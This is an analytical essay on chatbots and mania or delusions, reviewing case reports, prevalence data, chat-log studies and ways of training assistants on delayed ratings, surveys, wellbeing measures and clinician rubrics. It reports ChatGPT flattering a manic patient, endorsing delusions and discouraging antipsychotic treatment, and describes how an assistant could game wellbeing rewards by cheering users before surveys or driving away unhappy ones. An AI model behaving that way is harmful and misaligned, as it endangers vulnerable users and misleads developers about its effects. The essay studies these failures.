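*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) draws on a transcript of the conversation, which most case reports lack. The patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, had taken a large amount of psilocybin at a recreational event, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next week he was euphoric, talked rapidly and approached strangers. He slept about five hours in total over six nights. He also spent long periods talking to GPT-4o, which he said was helping him make sense of the psychedelic experience.

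He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected and that scientists should study it. ChatGPT told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked whether he could become a billionaire by sharing his insights, it praised his "billion-pound brain". It also suggested ways to brand and promote his revelations. When he mentioned his insomnia, it told him he was "glowing from the inside out".

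In the most troubling exchange, he asked what mania was. ChatGPT correctly replied that it usually involves a loss of insight, then suggested that he still had insight because he was checking in and wanted care. But a person can notice one symptom and miss the rest. Hospital staff found that the man's insight was limited and mostly concerned his lack of sleep.

Some of ChatGPT's replies were sensible. The patient was confident about leaving his job for a career in music, and it advised him not to do so without a plan. It also told him to get enough sleep and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But this advice came with so much praise that the conversation as a whole still supported his grandiose beliefs.

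His partner and a friend took him to an emergency department, where he turned down olanzapine, an antipsychotic, partly because of what the chatbot had told him. Doctors judged that he lacked the capacity to decide about admission and detained him under the Mental Health Act. On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine and also received sleeping tablets and psychological treatment. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". Within two weeks his sleep was normal, his grandiose ideas had weakened and his insight had improved.

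He later spent six weeks in a private unit. He was hypomanic at first and stopped taking olanzapine, but still recovered. Looking back, he wrote, "At the time, I believed I was thinking more clearly than ever." If asked that week, he would probably have rated ChatGPT's replies as excellent.

Shah and Morrin think that the drugs were the more likely cause and that any contribution from the chatbot is speculative. That seems right, given how much he had taken and how little he had slept. There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment. It had discouraged him from taking olanzapine, and he gave its advice as a reason for refusing.

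### Allan Brooks's 300 hours

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old man with no history of mental illness, became convinced that he had discovered a new form of mathematics. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission. According to Futurism, the transcripts contained more than a million words, written over about a month.

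Fortune (2025) reports that Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT took more than 300 hours. ChatGPT encouraged his grandiose beliefs throughout, and also led him to believe that the technology underpinning the modern world was in imminent danger. Brooks held these beliefs for about three weeks before Google's chatbot, Gemini, helped him break free of them. He was shaken, felt betrayed and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

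Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe what appears to be the same case, which they say began with a school assignment for the man's son and involved insomnia, anxiety, paranoia and loss of appetite. Grandiose beliefs and insomnia occur in mania but also in other conditions, and none of these accounts includes a diagnosis for Brooks.

Brooks spent 300 hours with ChatGPT over 30 days, an average of ten hours a day. A company that judged ChatGPT by engagement would have counted him among its greatest successes, although much of what kept him talking was fear. In both his case and Shah and Morrin's, a different chatbot responded more sensibly. Shah and Morrin's patient later gave another language model the same prompt, and it suggested that he speak to a doctor. A second chatbot may do better because its developers trained it differently,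 or because it hasn't spent weeks agreeing with the user.

### How often it happens

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives the most widely quoted estimate, that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Shah and Morrin put the number of users at 560,000 a week.

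The 0.07% estimate doesn't separate mania from psychosis. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) note in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that it comes from OpenAI's own automated classifiers. OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one healthy user in 3,000, about half of the 0.07% would be false alarms. They would also miss manic users whose conversations showed no sign of mania, such as someone who used ChatGPT only for spreadsheets.

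Even an exact figure wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill. About 0.6% of people have bipolar I disorder at some point in their lives, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are manic in any given week.

It is also unclear from the two percentages whether these users send more messages than others, as the earlier worked example assumed. If they send an average number, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of an emergency. If they send ten times as many, which is also plausible, about one in 70 does.

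Psychiatrists at Aarhus University in Denmark searched the records of roughly 54,000 patients with diagnosed mental illness and found 181 notes that mentioned chatbots, Futurism reports. Olisaeloka and colleagues put the number of patients with documented harm at 38, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Intensive use seemed especially risky for patients prone to delusions or mania.

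By coincidence, 38 out of 54,000 is also 0.07%. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in one week, while the Danish team counted patients whose notes linked a chatbot to harm, so neither figure confirms the other. The Danish figure is probably too low, since a chatbot appears in the notes only if someone mentions it. In an American survey cited in *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

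The largest published collection of individual reports comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that the group gathered between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians read each account and judged that 16 showed signs of mania and 102 showed clear delusions. Of those 102, 58 involved grandiose beliefs and 35 persecutory ones, and in 50 the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 accounts, 39 people had gone into hospital and 31 had lost a job.

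About half of the reports came from the people affected and half from relatives, partners, friends or others. The two groups described rather different problems.

| Feature in the report | Reported by the person affected (95) | Reported by someone else (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Mania | 5% | 12% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20% | 46% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Loss of sleep | 19% | 12% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 38% | 26% |

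Psychiatrists would expect part of this pattern, because people who lack insight are unlikely to report that they lack it. Loss of sleep is an exception, which the people affected mentioned more often than others did. This fits the earlier suggestion that a person can report sleeping little even when he can't see it as a symptom. But the two columns describe different people, and relatives may be more likely to write in about severe cases.

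Nobody can calculate a rate from these reports, because people sent them in to describe harm. Chandra and colleagues cite the same group's count of almost 300 cases, and also press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. The group also supplied some of the chat logs described next, and Brooks helped to recruit participants. Because these sources overlap, adding up their cases would count some people more than once.

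### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. The study included only logs that showed evidence of delusions.

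Nine of the 19 people had developed pseudoscientific theories, much as the man with the physics theory had. One believed they had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared them to Einstein. Another planned to tell space agencies about a way to see into the future.

The team defined 28 behaviours, 18 by the chatbot and ten by the user. Because there were so many messages, they used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score each one from 0 to 10 for every behaviour that applied to its sender. A score above a set threshold counted as a match. Three people then checked each message in a sample of 560. The table shows the results most relevant to grandiosity, averaged over participants. It also shows the share of the model's matches in the sample that most of the human raters accepted.

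| Behaviour | Share of that side's messages | Matches that human raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for grand significance bears most directly on mania, but it is also the least reliable. Human raters accepted fewer than a third of the matches they checked, and they hardly agreed on what counted. If the same proportion held throughout the logs, the true figure would be about 12%, but 13 messages are too few for a firm estimate. The finding that chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did is more reliable, because the model's error rate was similar for both.

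The researchers also found that the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot implied that it was sentient. Conversations tended to continue longer after messages attributing grand significance, too.

The analysis can't show that flattery kept people talking. It compared messages at the same relative position in each conversation, such as halfway through, and more messages always remain at that point in a long conversation than in a short one. The result therefore means only that long conversations contain more flattering messages, which would also happen if the most absorbed users elicited more flattery.

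A later study by many of the same researchers, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), gives better evidence that conversation length itself matters. The researchers had newer models write the next reply in 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations. With GPT-5.4, adding 100 earlier messages from the same conversation raised the rate of delusion-related replies by about four percentage points. An increase remained after the researchers controlled for how often the earlier replies had been delusion-related. OpenAI also acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

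The 28 behaviours in the original study did not include elevated mood, rapid speech or lack of sleep, and the researchers had no medical records. The logs are therefore good evidence of what chatbots wrote to people with grandiose beliefs, but they don't show how many of those people were manic.

### Trigger, amplifier or symptom

Psychiatrists disagree about what the chatbot contributes. It might trigger an episode in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen one that had already begun. It might also make no difference, and people who are becoming manic may simply talk to chatbots a great deal, just as they may phone friends at night or fill notebooks. Olisaeloka and colleagues favour the explanation that the user's vulnerability and the chatbot's agreement reinforce each other, but consider it equally plausible that existing illness leads to heavy use, which makes the illness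 worse.

These possibilities predict different things.

| Role of the chatbot | Expected order of events | Expected effect of a less flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Heavy use, then less sleep and elevated mood | Fewer people have episodes |
| Amplifier | First symptoms, then heavy use, then faster worsening | About as many episodes, but milder or shorter ones |
| Outlet for symptoms | First symptoms, then heavy use | The same episodes, with different conversations |

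It is hard to tell whether an all-night chatbot conversation is a cause or a result of mania, because losing sleep can bring on mania and mania reduces the need for sleep. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical professional who began using GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep while on call. She came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother, and arrived at hospital agitated and talking fast. She was also taking prescribed stimulants. ChatGPT had warned her that it could never replace her brother, but it also assured her that she wasn't crazy. Her sleep loss began before she used the chatbot, which is evidence against the chatbot being the sole trigger, but it could still have made things worse by keeping her up for another night.

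In the case Shah and Morrin reported, drug use, lack of sleep and heavy chatbot use all came within about a week, so their effects are hard to separate. The patient's recovery doesn't help, because he gave up ChatGPT at the same time as he stopped taking drugs, entered hospital and started treatment. The man who became ill while writing his thesis had not taken drugs, so his case is more informative. To tell whether his ChatGPT use came first, his doctors would need to compare the dates of his messages with independent evidence of when his sleep and energy changed, such as phone or smartwatch data.

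*Chatbots and delusions* (Østergaard, 2025) suggests that a chatbot could make mania worse by raising a person's mood and self-esteem, keeping pace with their racing thoughts, encouraging sexual impulsiveness and depriving them of sleep. Østergaard argues that agreement with false beliefs may not be the main danger. To illustrate this, he opened a ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least hypomanic. ChatGPT matched his excitement, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress he had met at a family dinner, and produced a pitch for a cryptocurrency linked to astrology.

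This was one conversation, and he admits he may have prompted the chatbot to respond as it did. But if he is right, an assistant that gets every fact correct could still harm someone like the man with the physics theory by being enjoyable to talk to at four in the morning.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the chat logs of 19 people to test whether chatbots influence users or merely echo them. Their model predicts whether a user's next message will endorse a delusion:

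log-odds = baseline + b₁ × (influence of the user's earlier delusional messages) + b₂ × (influence of the chatbot's)

Each delusional message adds to the influence, which then fades at a steady rate. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's next message. Removing b₂ made the predictions clearly worse, but it should have made little difference if the chatbot only echoed the user. The researchers then compared how strong each kind of influence was and how long it lasted.

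| Influence | Initial strength | Turns until half is gone | Average build-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.09 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest cumulative effect, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Once a chatbot has told someone that he is a genius, it tends to stay consistent with that claim.

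The result supports influence in both directions, but as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge, one thing can help predict another without causing it. Suppose a man's mood is rising and he sends an excited message that contains nothing delusional. The chatbot replies with a grandiose claim, and then he makes one too. In the model, his claim would count partly as the chatbot's influence, although he might have made it anyway. The labels also contain errors. If the classifier misses a delusion in the user's message, the chatbot's reply may reflect it, and the reply will then seem more influential than it was.

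Most of the 86 reports in Morrin and colleagues' collection that gave a date described harm that began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released and withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and introduced memory across conversations. These changes may have contributed, but more people were also using chatbots by then, and the support group opened its reporting form in August, when people would have remembered events from the previous few months more easily.

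Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately provoking delusions in an experiment would be unethical. But companies already randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant, as OpenAI did before releasing the April update, and they could check afterwards whether signs of mania were more common in one group. With about 150,000 people in each group, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.10% in the share of users showing these signs. It would need to look at evidence such as overnight use as well as grandiose language, because a flattering assistant might make people write more grandly without making them ill. Random assignment would also balance out differences in drug use and earlier sleep loss.

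### Whether ratings produced these replies

No published case shows that rewarding a model for users' ratings produced the harmful replies. The case reports describe what ChatGPT wrote, but not how OpenAI had trained it or whether the patients ever clicked thumbs-up. Shah and Morrin reasonably suggest that the replies to their patient may reflect GPT-4o's known sycophancy at the time, but they don't trace that sycophancy to ratings.

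Other explanations are possible. Mehta and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot may continue a grandiose conversation largely because of its own earlier messages. Shah and Morrin note that their patient could have used a separate chat, which they didn't see, to ask ChatGPT to be supportive. ChatGPT also flattered users before the update in which OpenAI says it added the thumbs reward.

*DelusionEval* shows that the choice of model matters. Given the same conversations, GPT-4o produced delusion-related replies 50% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4 and 64% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models differ in too many ways to single out ratings as the reason. For instance, OpenAI had also retrained its models with advice from clinicians by the time of GPT-5.4. A developer could test the effect of ratings directly, without involving patients, by training two copies of a model, one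 with the thumbs reward and one without, and running both on these conversations.

Lawsuits may eventually reveal some of the companies' training records. Moore and colleagues mention seven suits that two legal groups filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging harms that included delusions, dependency and suicide. The researchers also report that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers the following month, demanding safeguards against harm from "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

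## Asking later: delayed ratings, surveys and outcome measures

The man who became manic after taking psilocybin would probably have rated ChatGPT's replies much lower after he recovered than during the episode. A developer could therefore ask users for ratings later, or ask them something other than whether they liked a reply. Later ratings work well when the user was only missing information, because people often learn within a day or two how the advice turned out. They help less when the user's judgement is impaired, because a mood episode rarely ends that quickly.

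### Rating advice after its consequences

People who rate advice on the spot are partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself can distort that prediction. If a shop's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a television has 8K resolution, the customer expects a better purchase than he'll get and rates the chatbot highly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting the rating only after the customer has seen the outcome. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so their method simulates them:

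1. A language model plays a customer who needs a certain feature and asks the chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot has the full list of features.
2. The customer buys a product or leaves.
3. A "world model", also a language model, supplies the outcome, for example that the television lacks 8K resolution.
4. The simulated customer compares two versions of the service, knowing how each turned out, and picks the better one.
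5. The developers train the chatbot on these choices with a standard preference method.

The chatbot's sales talk has no effect on what the world model reports about the product, so exaggeration no longer earns a better rating.

Liang and colleagues also scored how well the customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the needed feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. The table shows results for one small model with simulated customers and another with 200 real people who made pretend purchases.

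| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: actual benefit | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| Real people: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Real people: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real people: actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Real people: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

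Real people rated the two chatbots almost equally before they learned the outcome, so a company relying on those ratings would have had little reason to prefer the honest one. The world model used to simulate outcomes didn't have to be very accurate. The actual benefit was still positive, at 0.12, when the small chatbot's own model simulated them.

A longer view of the consequences makes the rating more reliable. Liang and colleagues prove that the error in comparing two outcomes is at most

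γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where N is the number of steps the evaluator sees after the advice, and γ, a number just below 1, is how much each step counts relative to the one before. As a share of the largest possible difference between two outcomes, this is γ^(N+1). If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, a rating after two days could miss up to 97% of that difference. After 90 days the figure is 40%, and after a year it is under 3%.

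But the proof assumes that the evaluator's underlying preferences stay the same. An evaluator whose standards change with his mood could see every consequence and still judge them differently in March than in June.

Simulation could in principle avoid this problem, since a world model can simulate a year in seconds. For the man with the physics theory, the model would have to infer from one excited conversation that he was in an episode, when it would end and what he would have lost by then. In the shopping experiment, the model only had to show whether a product had a feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences with many stages would need a more elaborate simulation.

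### Asking real users again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested delayed ratings in everyday life. Their browser extension, BITE, asks people to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on topics such as travel, shopping and job applications. It then checks their Gmail for a message on the same topic with similar wording, perhaps a hotel booking, and asks whether they would change the rating.

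Eight people used BITE for two weeks. They had 182 conversations and rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings fell for 32 of these 71 conversations and rose for eight. One participant, an estate agent, confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described. Then one of them pointed out that the policy was no longer in force.

The drop in trust could still be due to chance (p = .045), since the researchers tested five kinds of rating on very few people. Being questioned repeatedly may also make people more sceptical. One participant said the surveys had made her notice how readily the assistant affirmed her.

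Other researchers use an even shorter delay. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to learn from the user's next message. The model reassesses its reply in light of that message, and training treats any word that now seems less likely as a probable mistake. This suits complaints such as "I said YES or NO only". But if the man with the physics theory answers praise with "Yes, exactly!", his message gives no sign that the praise was a mistake.

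### When the delay is shorter than the episode

Two days is short compared with most episodes. In *Changes in thyroid function levels in female patients with first-episode bipolar disorder*, patients with a first manic or hypomanic episode had already been ill for 23 days on average when researchers assessed them. *Differential characteristics of bipolar I and II disorders* gives a median of eight weeks for episodes in bipolar I disorder, although this includes depression.

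Suppose the man's mood stays high for five weeks after his conversation with the assistant, he is depressed for the next two months, and then he recovers. The table shows how he might rate the reply that called his theory brilliant.

| When the company asks | His state | What has happened | His likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Elated | Nothing yet | Excellent |
| Two days later | Elated | He has resigned and feels free | Excellent, perhaps more so |
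| Ten days later | Elated | He has sent his theory to physicists | Excellent |
| Eight weeks later | Depressed | He has no salary and no replies | Terrible, like much else |
| Six months later | Well | He knows most of the consequences | Harmful |

A developer who trained on answers from the first ten days would reward the praise, while one who waited six months would penalise it. Asking three times in those ten days wouldn't help, because all three answers would come from the same elevated mood.

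Asking in advance has a similar problem. A developer might compare the man's verdict while elated with his views from two weeks earlier, but his mood could already have been rising by then. The review *Initial and relapse prodromes in adult patients with episodes of bipolar disorder* found that the early-warning phase before a manic or hypomanic relapse lasted 7 to 30 days on average in most studies, so a safe baseline would have to be at least a month or two old.

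The company may also have replaced the model within those six months. Users' later judgments would still be useful for testing. With users' permission, the company could keep the conversations they came to regret and see how its newer models reply to them.

### Which verdict should count

Later ratings can also be unreliable. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. If training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health and help her order fast food. Alice is then sincerely satisfied, but only because the assistant has changed what satisfies her. Similarly, in the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude confirmed users' claims to be prophets. Any who still believed this six months later would presumably still approve of the reply.

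There are also serious reasons to count the verdict the man gives while elated. He is the one having the experience, and his pleasure is real. Six months later he will know how things turned out, which nobody knew at the time, and he may blame reasonable encouragement for a result that was bad luck. If the company reaches him while he is depressed, his judgement may be no better than it was when he was elated. Carroll and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. If only later verdicts count, no assistant should encourage the would-be poet. A company that can dismiss what people want because they are excited could also dismiss any preference it finds inconvenient.

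These are good reasons to let the man decide about his own job, but weaker reasons to train on his rating, because training changes how the assistant replies to other people, who never chose his risks. The verdict he gives while elated may also conflict with both the one he would have given two months earlier and the one he gives after recovering. If so, the elated verdict is the exception, and the argument against it doesn't depend on giving his later self special authority. If he still valued the praise once he was well, his approval would deserve more weight.

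Carroll and colleagues consider letting the developer choose which state of the person should be the judge, but that requires the developer to take a moral position. They also consider using the states the person would have gone through without the assistant, but for this man those might also include mania. A more modest option would be to leave a rating out of training whenever the same person's verdicts conflict. The developer would lose some data but wouldn't have to declare either verdict correct.

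### Lessons from social media

Social media companies have been asking users better questions for years. They rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, and some also ask users whether a post was "worth your time". *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which used questions about individual posts. In a 15-day test at Facebook, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12%.

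These surveys have a major advantage over feedback buttons because the company chooses whom to ask. If it asks every user equally often, the most active users no longer supply most of the answers. In the earlier worked example, this would cut elated users' share of the ratings on grandiose plans from 91% to 26%, and the elating reply would lose nearly all its lead.

But few people answer, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a post with an above-average prediction gets an above-average answer only 56% of the time.

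The wording of a question also changes the answers. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and participants said that most people choose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube responded by adding options up to "absolutely outstanding". These might help separate good videos from adequate ones, but they wouldn't show whether a user was delighted or manic.

People's stated preferences differ from what they engage with. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones in their feeds. Twitter's algorithm selected angrier political tweets than a chronological feed did, and users wanted the algorithm's political tweets less (by 0.18 standard deviations). When the researchers simulated a feed based on stated preferences, it had less anger and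 more happiness, but also fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and just as much hostility towards them. Asking people what they want can therefore filter out things that challenge them as well as some things they dislike seeing. The man with the physics theory would probably say he wanted more praise and fewer objections.

Changing what people see may also do little for their wellbeing. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of re-ranking Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, meant to improve social relations or knowledge of the news. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension that either applied one of these rankings or left their feeds alone. Over six months, the new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of different parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations, but had no detectable effect on wellbeing. People also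 reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, so a company that judged the feeds by users' experience would have rejected the new rankings even though they reduced hostility.

### Retention over months and years

Measuring engagement over a longer period can correct some mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and grown.

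In both cases, people seem to have tired of poor content and eventually changed their behaviour. But retention can't detect harm from something people don't tire of. Someone may keep returning to an assistant because it is useful, or because he is lonely, dependent or frightened. The man would also count as a lost user whether he stopped using the assistant because he had recovered and gone back to work or because he was in hospital.

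The period matters here too. The second-week check that Han and colleagues made at Meta would fall well inside a five-week episode.

### Wellbeing scores as a reward

A company could also measure wellbeing directly. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, proposes turning measures of users' long-term outcomes into training rewards or into limits that a model must not cross. It draws on established scales for loneliness, dependence, wellbeing and other outcomes.

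Dropout is one obstacle. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey, 5,700 to the second and 3,739 to the third, about 22% of the first. Those who left resembled those who stayed on the characteristics the researchers compared. That is reassuring about the average participant, but a company can't learn from it whether people stopped answering because they had become ill.

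Surveys need many respondents to detect small effects. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that ranking changes usually change broad measures such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between two versions, a company would need about 6,300 completed surveys per version. If only 22% of people finished the survey, it would have to start with about 28,000 people per version. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 to evaluate a major change to its feed and found no difference in general wellbeing.

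An effect on elated users alone would be almost impossible to find this way. Detecting a drop of a full standard deviation in 0.07% of users would take about 32 million completed surveys per version.

Even a clear survey result wouldn't show which replies caused it. Someone who receives 30 replies a day for three months will have received about 2,700 before filling in the survey. The simplest method gives them all the same reward, so a soup recipe gets as much credit or blame as advice to quit a job. Randomly assigning users to different versions of an assistant can show that one version is better than another without identifying which replies made the difference. Wellbeing surveys are therefore better suited to choosing between finished versions than to training on individual replies.

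Mitchell and colleagues suggest estimating people's scores from what they write, which would avoid both the surveys and the wait. They warn that such estimates can be badly biased, and that people may have a problem they never mention. A model would also need to keep track of time. They point out that ten mentions of low mood in one conversation may be idle curiosity, while one a week for ten weeks is more worrying. Similarly, one night of three hours' sleep means little, but six such nights mean much more.

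An assistant rewarded for wellbeing scores could also learn to raise them without improving anyone's life:

- It could cheer people up just before the survey.
- It could persuade them that their lives were going well, as Alice's assistant did.
- It could put off unhappy users. If 900 people score 7 out of 10 and 100 score 3, the average is 6.6. If those 100 leave, it rises to 7.0, although nobody feels better.

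The assistant doesn't have to plan any of this, because training reinforces whatever comes before a high score. Elation can also raise scores on scales such as the WHO-5, so a version of the assistant that made a few people hypomanic might score slightly higher than one that didn't. Asking people about functioning as well as feeling, and following up those who leave, would close some of these loopholes.

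### Sleep, spending and contact with others

Facts about how someone is living depend less on their mood than ratings do. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, because people in very different states can write similar things. They recommend asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view, how activated they are and how strongly they want to continue, then finding out how they slept that night and what they did afterwards. An elated user would probably report a strong urge to continue. Morrin and colleagues would treat that as a possible sign of risk, but it would count as success on an engagement measure.

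For the man with the physics theory, the most useful signs would be several nights of little sleep, unusual spending and less contact with friends, all compared with his own normal pattern. An assistant's records already give a rough indication of his sleep, because they show when he sends messages. Tracking his spending and contact with friends would require access to his phone, bank account or private messages.

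False alarms would be common. Suppose a warning based on night-time messages picks up 80% of elated users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, including night-shift workers and parents of newborn babies. If 0.07% of users are elated, only about one in 90 flagged users would be elated. A flag might justify a gentle question about sleep, but not a call to a relative.

These signs could also mislead a company that used them as rewards. An assistant rewarded for fewer messages at night might help the man get to bed, or it might annoy him until he switched to another chatbot and stayed up just as late. The company's records would show the same drop in messages either way.

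Researchers have suggested ways to limit the surveillance. BITE keeps browsing history on the user's computer and asks permission to share only the period between a conversation and the related email. Mitchell and colleagues recommend renewing consent as a study goes on, and mention local differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before it leaves a person's device. The noise largely cancels out in an average over many people, so a company could still compare two versions of an assistant. It would also hide changes in any one person's sleep. Morrin and colleagues want people to donate transcripts that researchers can link to hospital admissions and changes in medication, with consent and strict limits on access. The records would be valuable for research but would arrive too late to guide most replies.

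Asking for consent each time is a particular problem in mania, because the company would be asking the man while he was elated. He might share everything without a second thought, or refuse because he has never felt better. While he was well, he could instead agree to future monitoring, much as some patients write advance statements. If he withdrew that agreement during a manic episode, the company would have to decide whether to respect the withdrawal.

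## Judging the reply instead of the user's mood: clinicians, written principles and limits

A developer can't wait six months for the man with the physics theory to recover, and few users would let a company watch their bank accounts. The developer could instead ask someone else, such as a psychiatrist, to read the conversation that week. Unlike the man, the psychiatrist isn't elated and has no stake in the theory. The psychiatrist only has to judge whether the reply was a good one to give someone who had written what he wrote, and doesn't have to diagnose him, which would be hard to do from a transcript.

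Clinicians can't read millions of conversations, so developers also use language models to apply clinicians' standards or a set of written principles.

### Ideal answers and rubrics

Clinicians can write an ideal answer for the assistant to imitate. They can also write a rubric, which lists what a good reply should do and gives points for each item. A rubric suits reinforcement learning better, because a judge can use it to score any reply, including ones that nobody thought of in advance. Here is an invented rubric for the message the man sent at four in the morning:

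| What a good reply does | Points |
|---|---|
| Leaves open whether the theory is right and suggests a way to check it | 3 |
| Asks about his sleep, or how this week compares with a normal one | 3 |
| Suggests waiting before he resigns | 2 |
| Responds warmly to his excitement | 2 |

The reply that called his theory brilliant scores 2 out of 10, for warmth. A reply that asked about his sleep, urged him to keep his job, told him to see a doctor and refused to discuss physics would score 5. His delight at the first reply and his probable annoyance at the second don't affect the scores.

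OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped the company by writing ideal answers, rating replies from different models or giving advice. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in conversations that show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence, and asked outside experts to review them. It then used the guides to train and test an update to GPT-5, which it released on 3 October 2025. It also amended the Model Spec to say more explicitly that models should respond safely and empathetically to possible signs of delusion or mania.

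OpenAI measured the change in three ways. The last row comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), in which a language model did the grading.

| Evidence on psychosis, mania and similar conversations | Older model | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings of 677 replies to hard conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |
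| AI grading of more than 1,000 hard conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025 | 90% (from 72.7% of replies to 7.4%) |

The 90% figure probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI built that test around cases its existing models handled badly, so almost any new model will score better on it. OpenAI also trained the update on the same guides that defined a good answer. The clinicians' 39% is more convincing, though it compares the update with a different model, and OpenAI doesn't report how many undesired replies remained.

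None of these figures covers mania alone. A model could have improved a lot with frightened, paranoid users and hardly at all with euphoric ones, and the totals would not show the difference. The example OpenAI published for delusional beliefs involves a terrified user who thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The reply offers breathing exercises and other ways to calm panic, which would be little use to a euphoric user.

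### How well experts agree

Clinicians often disagree about these replies. OpenAI reports that pairs of experts agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. If both had guessed at random, calling half of the replies desirable, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so their actual agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

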